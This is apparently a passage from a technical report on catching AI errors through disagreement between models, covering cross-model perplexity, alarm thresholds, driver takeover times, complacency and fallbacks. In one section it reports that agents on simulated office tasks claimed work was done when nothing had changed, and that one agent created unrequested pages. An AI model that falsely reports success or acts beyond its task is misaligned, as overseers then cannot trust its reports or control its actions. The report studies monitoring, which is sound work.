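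The arbitrator therefore has to compare meanings, usually with the help of another model. One method turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and measures how close the lists are. Another asks a language model to judge whether the answers agree. Either method adds a source of error. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model that graded translated database code and changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

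Longer texts can agree on some points and contradict each other on others. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its measure and mentions authors who cite the same sources but reach opposite conclusions.

### Reading an answer instead of writing one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token it knows. A second model can therefore read the first model's answer and calculate how probable each token was, without writing an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turn this into two warning scores:

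1. The primary model answers a question, choosing the most probable token at each step.
2. The secondary model receives the question followed by that answer.
3. In one forward pass (a single run through the network), the secondary model calculates its probabilities at every position in the answer.
4. The arbitrator combines these probabilities into a score.

Let the answer have *n* tokens, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the secondary model gives to token *i* after reading the question and the earlier tokens. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) is

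CMP = exp[−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*].

If the secondary model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, CMP is about 1.2. If the middle probability is 0.01 instead, CMP rises to 5.0. A high value means the secondary model gave the answer a low probability.

Cross-model entropy (CME) uses the entropy *H*ᵢ of the secondary model's probabilities at each position, which is higher when they are more spread out:

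CME = (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₙ)/*n*.

In Gorbett and Jana's example, the primary model outputs that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Suppose the year is a single token, and the secondary model assigns 98% to 1941 and 2% to 1942. CMP is then 50 and CME is 0.14 bits. If the secondary model instead assigns 2% to each of 50 years, including 1942, CMP is still 50, but CME is 5.6 bits. A high CMP can therefore occur either when the secondary model is confident in a different answer or when it is uncertain.

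Entropy distinguishes the two cases, but it can be a misleading warning signal because it is low when the secondary model is sure that the answer is wrong. The entropy at each position depends only on the tokens before it, so for a one-token answer, CME measures only how unsure the secondary model is about the question, regardless of the answer.

The arbitrator needs only the primary model's text, so the primary model can be a closed product. The secondary model must provide its probabilities, which rules out products that return only text.

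### Results on seven small models

Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models from five families, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. They used up to 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia questions), and GSM8K (arithmetic problems that take several steps). The models answered TriviaQA both with and without a passage to read. The table gives the AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones, averaged over all pairs of models.

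| Benchmark | Primary's own entropy | Primary's own perplexity | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

CMP helped most on MMLU, where it was the best of the four scores in 12 of 15 pairs. With OLMo-7B as the primary model and Qwen-7B as the secondary, CMP scored 0.896. OLMo's own entropy scored 0.503, so it barely indicated which answers were wrong.

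On TriviaQA, the primary model's own scores were often better than the new scores. When Llama-3-8B answered with a passage and Qwen-7B checked it, Llama's own perplexity scored 0.885 and CMP scored 0.772. With Mistral-7B as the primary model and Qwen-7B as the secondary, CMP fell to 0.421, which is worse than guessing. The abstract's claim that both new scores beat the primary model's own uncertainty across the benchmarks is therefore too broad. CMP may have done worse partly because it can penalise a correct answer phrased in an unexpected way, as Gorbett and Jana acknowledge.

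The gain on GSM8K was small, possibly because an average over a long solution can hide one bad step. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and a wrong digit has 0.001, CMP rises only from 1.05 to 1.13. But when Gorbett and Jana scored just the final number, the results were slightly worse, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. The secondary model may also assign a high probability to a wrong total because it has already read the faulty working that leads to it.

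Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU, differences in training matter more than having a more accurate secondary model. They found almost no correlation between CMP's performance and the gap in accuracy between the two models. But their results for individual pairs weaken the case for using a model from a different family. Two small models, Qwen-0.5B and Llama-1B, were each checked by a larger model from their own family and by one from another. In all seven comparisons across the benchmarks, CMP worked better with the model from the same family, though in one case by only 0.001. On MMLU, CMP scored 0.841 when Qwen-7B checked Qwen-0.5B and 0.749 when Llama-3-8B did. Models from the same family may format and phrase answers more similarly, which would reduce false alarms. An engineer using CMP may therefore have to choose between a secondary model with similar wording and one with different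 errors.

The secondary model was always at least as accurate as the primary, and often much more so. An engineer might therefore use the secondary model's answers instead, unless running that model on every question costs too much. For this reason, Gorbett and Jana also used the scores to decide which questions to pass on to the secondary model. Suppose the primary model is right 42% of the time and the secondary 72%. Passing on a random half of the questions should give 57% accuracy, which recovers half of the gap.

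They averaged the recovered share over every possible proportion of questions passed on. By their formula, random choice scores 0.5 on this measure, although they write that it scores 0. CMP averaged 0.803 on MMLU, a large improvement over 0.5, and 0.628 on GSM8K, a small one. The primary model's own entropy scored 0.546 on MMLU and 0.583 on GSM8K. These averages exclude model pairs whose accuracy differed by five percentage points or less.

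### When the second model writes its own answer

Another check takes more compute. The secondary model also answers the question, and the two answers are compared as text. The next table gives the average AUROC for the same pairs. It also includes semantic entropy, which uses answers from the primary model only. The primary model answers ten times, a language-comparison model groups answers with the same meaning, and the score measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

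| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without a passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Ask the secondary model whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Compare two written answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Comparing written answers beat both CMP and CME on every benchmark. For an alarm that is either on or off, AUROC equals 1 minus the average of the false-alarm and miss rates. An AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K therefore means these two rates average about 10%.

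Part of that success comes from the much stronger secondary model, Qwen-7B, which answers 90% of the GSM8K problems correctly and so works almost like an answer key. But the method also did well when the two models were closer in accuracy. OLMo-7B is right 84% of the time, and comparing its answers with Qwen's scored 0.916, while CMP scored 0.739 and OLMo's own entropy scored 0.751. Arithmetic suits this method because two wrong solutions seldom end in the same number. On MMLU, which offers only a few options per question, the advantage over CMP nearly disappears.

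Asking the secondary model whether an answer was right worked little better than guessing, although language models often recognise a correct fact more reliably than they produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to confirm the right answer before they could give it. But Davidson and colleagues let their models reason first, whereas Gorbett and Jana only measured the probability of the word "Yes".

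Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact in the training data with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one if asked about it. A secondary model with this weakness would approve an outdated answer from the primary model, so the monitor would miss the error. If the secondary model had to write its own answer, it would probably give the new one and trigger the alarm.

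Davidson and colleagues' tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results for share prices and basketball scores, with the models better at recognizing less-covered facts than at recalling them. The tests measured how well each model produced and confirmed facts, not how well one could check the other.

### Confident answers and disagreement in meaning

A single model can also give different answers to the same question if it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities. Many systems treat strong agreement among these answers as a sign of confidence. But repeated answers from one network are not independent checks, because a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it every time.

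Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine repeated answers with answers from other models. They measure similarity in meaning and calculate three quantities:

- Self-variation is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models.
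- Cross-model disagreement is total uncertainty minus self-variation.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer, and that answer has an average similarity of 0.3 to other models' answers. Self-variation is 0, and total uncertainty and cross-model disagreement are both 0.7. If the model's answers instead vary, with an average similarity of 0.4 to one another, self-variation is 0.6. Cross-model disagreement is then only 0.1, although total uncertainty is still 0.7. Subtracting self-variation from total uncertainty keeps a model's inconsistency from counting as disagreement with other models.

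Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks. They compared ten answers from one model with ten from the group of five, two per model. On average, total uncertainty identified errors better than self-variation on every task. The AUROC gain was largest (0.15) on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-variation, wrong answers had clearly more cross-model disagreement than right ones.

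According to Hamidieh and colleagues, earlier methods saved money by consulting a second model only if the first gave inconsistent answers. Those methods miss the first model's confident errors, which are the ones a second model is most useful for catching.

The practical gains were smaller than one might expect from the AUROC figures. When the models declined to answer the 20% of HotpotQA questions with the highest uncertainty scores, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with self-variation. On TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was lower with total uncertainty (73.0%) than with self-variation (75.0%).

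The method works best when a question has one right answer and models make different mistakes. It works poorly on summaries, because many different summaries of an article can be good.

Larger models benefited too. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and 0.58 is still a weak warning signal. Hamidieh and colleagues also found that a secondary model less than half the size of the primary could improve on self-variation. This is encouraging for monitoring with less compute, although Gorbett and Jana did not test CMP with a less accurate secondary model.

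### An audit of agreement

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. Each participant collected 50 answers per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and the AIME mathematics competition.

On GPQA, gpt-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller gpt-4.1-mini but not more reliable. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of these. The smaller model reached the 80% level on 62% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. It was also slightly more accurate overall.

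Some of this consistency had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer across the different orders on only 35% of them. Any bias toward a particular letter affects all fifty answers to an unshuffled question in the same way. Two independent models may share that bias, so an engineer who compares them on multiple-choice questions should give each model the options in a different order.

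Ding then compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 of the GPQA questions, using each model's most common answer. The last column shows an estimate of how often two wrong answers would match by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong option.

| Model compared with gpt-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Share that matched | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
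| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The models from the two companies chose the same wrong option more often than expected, in line with the larger leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, the most capable of the three. Ding calls this check exploratory, and it used only ten answers per question from each Claude model. Some of the shared errors may also come from faulty questions.

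Still, the counts allow a rough comparison of two alarms. In the main audit, about 71% of gpt-4.1's wrong answers on GPQA had self-agreement of 80% or more, so an alarm that goes off below 80% would have missed them. If gpt-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as in the main audit, an alarm for disagreement with a Claude model would have missed 25% to 42% of its errors. The disagreement alarm would also go off more often, on 37% to 52% of questions, compared with 23% for the self-agreement alarm. An independent model therefore seems a better check than repeated answers from the primary model, even though the two models share many errors.

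Agreement between the companies' models was poor evidence that an answer was right. They agreed on 48% to 63% of the 46 questions, and by these counts between 21% and 45% of the agreed answers were wrong. The questions were chosen to be very hard, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday use.

### Looking into disagreements

Grynets and colleagues tested how well language models convert Oracle database code to PostgreSQL, another database system. One translation passed their checks although it behaved incorrectly. They discovered the mistake only because they tried a second model to save money, and its result differed.

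They conclude that agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and tendencies, but that disagreement is strong evidence that something should be checked. They add that two different outputs may both be acceptable. They base their argument on this one case and don't report how often disagreements led them to real faults. Disagreements about code can be fairly easy to settle, however, because an engineer can run both translations and the original on the same input and compare the results.

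### Comparing actions

Besides answering questions, agents use tools to send emails, edit records and create documents, so an arbitrator could compare these actions instead of the final messages. Grynets and colleagues gave six models the same 49 simulated office tasks. Each run began from an identical copy of the data, and the testbed recorded every change the agent made.

| Model | Runs with no changes | Of these, runs that claimed the work was done |
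|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 0 |

GPT-4o changed nothing in 27 runs and Sonnet 4.6 changed nothing in 13, so Sonnet acted on at least 14 tasks where GPT-4o did not. An arbitrator that compared actions would raise an alarm on all of them, but one that compared only final messages could miss the difference if both agents claimed success.

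A difference in actions doesn't show which agent is right. Sonnet created 13 pages that nobody had asked for, and an agent that does nothing may be correct when a task needs no change. Each model ran each task only once, and Grynets and colleagues had not yet scored whether the actions were correct. They also did not test the differences as an alarm, so the rates of false alarms and misses are unknown.

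Comparing agents is harder in real use than in a simulation. If the task is to send an email, only one agent should send it, so the secondary agent has to propose its action without carrying it out. Once the two agents choose different actions, their later steps are no longer comparable, because each would be responding to a different situation. The secondary agent could instead read everything the primary has done and propose only the next step. But it might then accept an earlier mistake, such as an invented customer number, as fact and agree with every action that follows from it.

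## Setting the alarm threshold and handing over to a person

Each alarm interrupts someone, such as a radiologist who has to reread a scan or a driver who has to look up and take the wheel, and often nothing was wrong. A lower threshold causes more of these interruptions but lets fewer errors through. For driving, Fridman and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest average of the false-alarm and miss rates. That average ignores how often trouble occurs on the road and how serious each kind of mistake is.

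### When an alarm is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the primary system's output is wrong, *M* the cost of missing an error, and *I* the cost of an intervention. If interventions always correct the error, an alarm is worth raising when

*p* × *M* > *I*.

Suppose a hospital judges a missed tumour to be 200 times as bad as having to read the scan a second time. It should then order a second reading whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.5%. If a wrong label in a photo archive is only twice as bad as having to check it, the label should be checked only when the chance of an error exceeds 50%.

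C. K. Chow worked out this trade-off in 1970 for classifiers with a reject option, meaning they can decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, the classifier declines when the probability of its best answer is below a cut-off, which depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a declined one. Some organisations instead start with a fixed limit on review, such as enough reviewers for 10% of cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that a cut-off is still the best policy in that case. The system answers the inputs with the lowest error probabilities and rejects the rest, choosing at random among any exactly on the cut-off.

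These rules need an error probability for each input, but two classifiers that return only labels provide just two probabilities, one for inputs where they agree and one for inputs where they disagree. In the MIT image experiment, ResNet-50 was wrong on 62.4% of the images where the networks disagreed and about 14% of the rest. If a check costs less than 14% of what an error costs, a person should check every image, and if it costs more than 62%, nobody should check any. Whether the networks agree affects the decision only when the cost is between those two figures. When an error could kill someone, a check probably costs far less than 14% of what an error does, so this kind of monitor is useful mainly when there are too few reviewers to check everything.

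Engineers often plot the available choices as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage here means the share of inputs that the system answers without help, which is different from the coverage of an N-version system. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs:

selective risk = errors on accepted inputs / number of accepted inputs.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes this as the risk of a "silent" failure. ResNet-50 alone has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 25.2%. Referring all disagreements to a person lowers coverage to 76.7% and selective risk to 13.9%. (The published figure of 10.7% counts the same remaining errors as a share of all the images.) Random referral also lowers coverage but leaves selective risk at about 25.2%. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) says that rejecting more inputs "can" reduce the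 risk. Whether it does depends on how well the warning score picks out errors.

Comparing labels gives only one point on the risk-coverage curve besides full coverage, while a graded score, such as the total difference between two steering angles, gives a point for every threshold. Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, but a user has to choose a single threshold, and the monitor with the better area may do worse at that threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) argues that evaluations should also allow for different measures of loss, because accuracy alone often fails when some classes are much rarer than others. An evaluation of a car's monitor could then penalise a missed pedestrian far more than a misread make of van.

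### How often a driver would hear a false alarm

Disengagement periods made up half of the windows in the MIT driving test but only 2.6% of the recorded driving. An average hour of driving therefore contained about 93 seconds of disengagement periods and 3,507 seconds of ordinary driving.

If the false-alarm and miss rates both equal their published average of 9.6%, the monitor correctly flags about 84 seconds an hour and falsely flags about 337 seconds. The table also shows two other pairs of rates with the same average.

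| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Seconds an hour flagged correctly | Seconds an hour flagged falsely | Share of flagged time that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.2% | 77 | 70 | 52% |
| 9.6% | 9.6% | 84 | 337 | 20% |
| 17.2% | 2% | 91 | 603 | 13% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured. With equal rates, only one flagged second in five is a true warning. The number of separate alarms depends on how the flagged seconds cluster. If each false alarm lasted three seconds, a driver would get one about every 32 seconds, compared with one disengagement about every four minutes.

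The MIT threshold minimises the plain average of the two error rates. Ordinary seconds outnumber disengagement seconds by about 38 to 1, so this threshold is the right choice only if missing a second of a disengagement period is about 38 times as bad as a second of false alarm. That ratio may be far too low when a car is drifting towards a barrier and far too high when a driver is taking an exit.

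### How long a driver needs

A correct alarm also has to leave the person enough time to act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from that request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way.

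One earlier analysis they describe covered 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with average takeover times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Another combined many studies, mostly experiments, and found averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses the second dataset, explains that each value is the average for a group of drivers under one condition. Individual drivers must therefore vary even more. Liang and colleagues add that the distribution has a long tail of slow responses, so a system designed for the average driver will leave some people with too little time.

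Traffic also affects how quickly drivers respond. In one study in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Researchers often allow seven seconds between the request and the point where the car can no longer handle the situation, but some studies suggest that this is too short for most drivers in real conditions. Recommendations in the review's examples range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated that these recommendations leave drivers an average of six seconds after their first input, such as putting a hand on the wheel, to finish regaining control.

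A disagreement alarm may not give that much warning. In the MIT car, a steady five-degree gap could take almost 0.9 seconds to trigger the alarm. If the driver then needed the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, a car at 108 km/h would travel about 108 metres before the driver did anything. When a map shows that the motorway section ends in a kilometre, the car can alert the driver early. Comparing two networks' steering angles usually can't provide such early warning, because the networks may not disagree until the difficulty is in view.

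The published times don't transfer directly to Autopilot. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that much takeover research uses driving simulators, and that many drivers who supervise a system like Autopilot step in without any request. Because there is no request to measure from, the study measures how long before the disengagement the driver first acted. Drivers who are already watching the road may respond faster than the averages suggest, while those who have stopped watching may respond more slowly.

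### Complacency and alarm fatigue

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes how people who supervise a reliable machine tend to become complacent or rely on it too much. ILANZ's conference slides, *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), distinguish automation complacency, in which the operator assumes that the system never fails and stops checking, from automation bias, in which the operator trusts the system so much that they ignore other evidence, including their own senses.

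Adding a monitor can make complacency worse, because a driver may take its silence to mean that all is well. Too many false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings. Even a correct request to take over can look like a false alarm if it comes too early. Liang and colleagues cite a warning that this is dangerous if the driver then decides not to respond.

Suppose a driver without a monitor catches half of a car's errors. Engineers add a monitor that flags 60% of the errors, and the driver catches 90% of the flagged ones. If the driver still catches half of the unflagged errors, the total caught rises to 74%. If complacency cuts the driver's success on unflagged errors to 10%, the total is 58%. If alarm fatigue also cuts the driver's success on flagged errors from 90% to 60%, the total is 40%, which is worse than having no monitor.

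These percentages are invented, but they show why an evaluation should include the person. A short demonstration like the MIT road test can't reveal complacency or alarm fatigue, because both develop with use.

### What people do with conflicting advice

Experiments give little support for the idea that a reviewer with more time might use a disagreement to work out which system is wrong. In the first experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw a second opinion from another person, which matched the AI's between 30% and 77% of the time, depending on the group.

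Participants who saw second opinions followed the AI's wrong advice less often, but they also followed its correct advice less often. Their accuracy did not change significantly. Because the AI was right three times out of four, losing one percentage point of accuracy on its correct answers cancels a gain of three points on its wrong ones. A second experiment, with 516 participants, gave similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI. In a third, with 336 participants, people could choose to ask for a second opinion. Those who did were sometimes better at resisting wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI.

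A later experiment found no visible effect of disagreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, using only the photographs, only the specifications, and then both. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones.

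| Separate assessments | Combined advice | What participants did | Assessments hidden | Assessments shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Right | Followed it | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Wrong | Overrode it | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Right | Followed it | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Wrong | Overrode it | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, including when the advice was wrong. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't predict accuracy, and the experiment can't show whether people would respond to disagreement that did predict errors. Nobody told the participants what disagreement meant or whether their decisions were correct.

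Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict. The MIT car displayed both steering angles all the time, so two closely matching lines might have reassured the driver even when both systems were wrong.

People also find unanimous advice from several models hard to resist. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested 260 people with one, three or five AI advisers, each 70% accurate. Participants made a prediction, read the advice, and then gave a final answer. When the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time if all three advisers were wrong. They kept it 60% of the time if one adviser dissented from the wrong majority. But dissent also made participants less likely to switch to a correct majority's answer. They did so 46% of the time, compared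 with 90% when the advisers were unanimous.

In two of the three tasks, participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five advisers gave no significant improvement over one. When five advisers split three to two, participants were no more accurate after reading the advice than before. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams that answered questions with two AI agents. The teams switched answers readily when the agents agreed, and ignored good advice more often when the agents disagreed.

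### Asking for an independent judgement

When two opinions conflict, a system can ask a person for a fresh judgement instead of asking them to choose between the two. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with over 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, and compared it with giving the AI's advice to one person.

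The tie-break procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. People who saw AI advice that contradicted their first answer mostly kept their own. They adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was correct, while the independent tie-breakers agreed with it in 71%. But the tie-breakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had seen the advice. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

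These results give a rough estimate of how often reviewers are wrong about disputed cases. The AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse in 13%. The tie-breaker was therefore wrong in about (21 × 0.29 + 13 × 0.53)/34 = 38% of the disputes. This figure doesn't apply directly to disputes between two image classifiers, because these disputes were between a person and an AI, and in some datasets people were barely better than guessing. It is still far above the zero error rate assumed for the reviewer in the MIT experiment.

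With that perfect reviewer, ResNet-50's error fell by 14.5 percentage points. If the reviewer is wrong on 20% of the referred images, the gain shrinks by about a third, to 9.8 points, and at 38% it is 5.6 points. Review would increase the error only if the reviewer were wrong on more than about 62% of these images, which is ResNet-50's own error rate on them.

Reviewer errors also change the rule for raising an alarm. If a reviewer corrects only a share *s* of the primary system's errors, an alarm is worth raising when *p* × *s* × *M* > *I*, where *I* must now include the harm done when the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The threshold should therefore be higher when the reviewer is mediocre. Using a better reviewer may be feasible. Berger and colleagues point out that senior staff could act as tie-breakers, since only a minority of cases need one.

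### When no person can act in time

If no person can respond in time, the system has to act by itself. It can slow down, stop, take the more cautious of the two outputs, or hand control to a simpler system. The same reasoning about costs applies to each. Suppose an uncorrected error costs 100 units. Slowing down costs 2 units and halves the expected harm, and stopping costs 15 units and removes 90% of it. The expected costs are then:

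| Chance of an error | Carry on | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3 | 15.2 |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| 50% | 50 | 27 | 20 |

With these invented costs, the best response is to carry on at 2%, slow down at 20% and stop at 50%. A monitor with a graded score can therefore use several thresholds, starting with a mild response, but a monitor that only reports whether two labels differ can't.

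**Slowing down** gives the car and the driver more time. Liang and colleagues describe cars that decelerate while they wait for the driver to take over. At 108 km/h, a car covers 210 metres in seven seconds. At 54 km/h, the same distance takes 14 seconds, and the car can brake to a stop in about a quarter of the distance it would need at 108 km/h. But slowing down doesn't correct a wrong steering command, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. If the car braked on every alarm in the equal-rates example above, it would be slowing for about seven minutes of every hour, mostly for no reason.

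Stopping works well where standing still is safe. It suited the railway signals around Gothenburg because a stationary train is usually in little danger. A car that stops in a motorway lane or on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. A car also has to steer while it brakes, so if the two systems disagree about steering, it needs some other way to choose its path.

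A classifier's equivalent of stopping is to give no answer. This is harmless in a photo archive, but it can delay treatment if a hospital uses the classifier to decide which patients to see first.

When two systems disagree, the more cautious output is easy to choose if one answer is clearly safer. If one network reads a speed limit as 30 and the other as 80, the car can obey the lower limit until it sees another sign, though driving at 30 on a fast road could be dangerous. Often neither output is clearly safer, as when two systems steer around an obstacle on opposite sides. The more cautious output can also be wrong. If the limit is 30 and the networks read 60 and 80, the car will still drive at twice the limit.

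**A simpler system** can take over completely, but it needs testing on the inputs that cause alarms. Those inputs tend to be difficult, so a good record in ordinary driving may be misleading. If the simpler system's failures overlapped with the primary system's as in the earlier example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, it would fail in about a third of the cases where the primary system had failed.

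An unfamiliar scene can make the fallback fail for the same reason it made the main system unreliable. If snow makes two steering networks disagree, it may also have covered the painted lane markings that the fallback follows. Ariane 5's backup unit had likewise already failed when it was needed.

The handover must also happen while the fallback can still handle the situation. For example, a fallback designed to bring a car gently to a halt may be unable to keep it in its lane if it takes over halfway round a sharp bend at high speed. Handing over early enough may require a lower alarm threshold, which brings more false alarms and unnecessary handovers.
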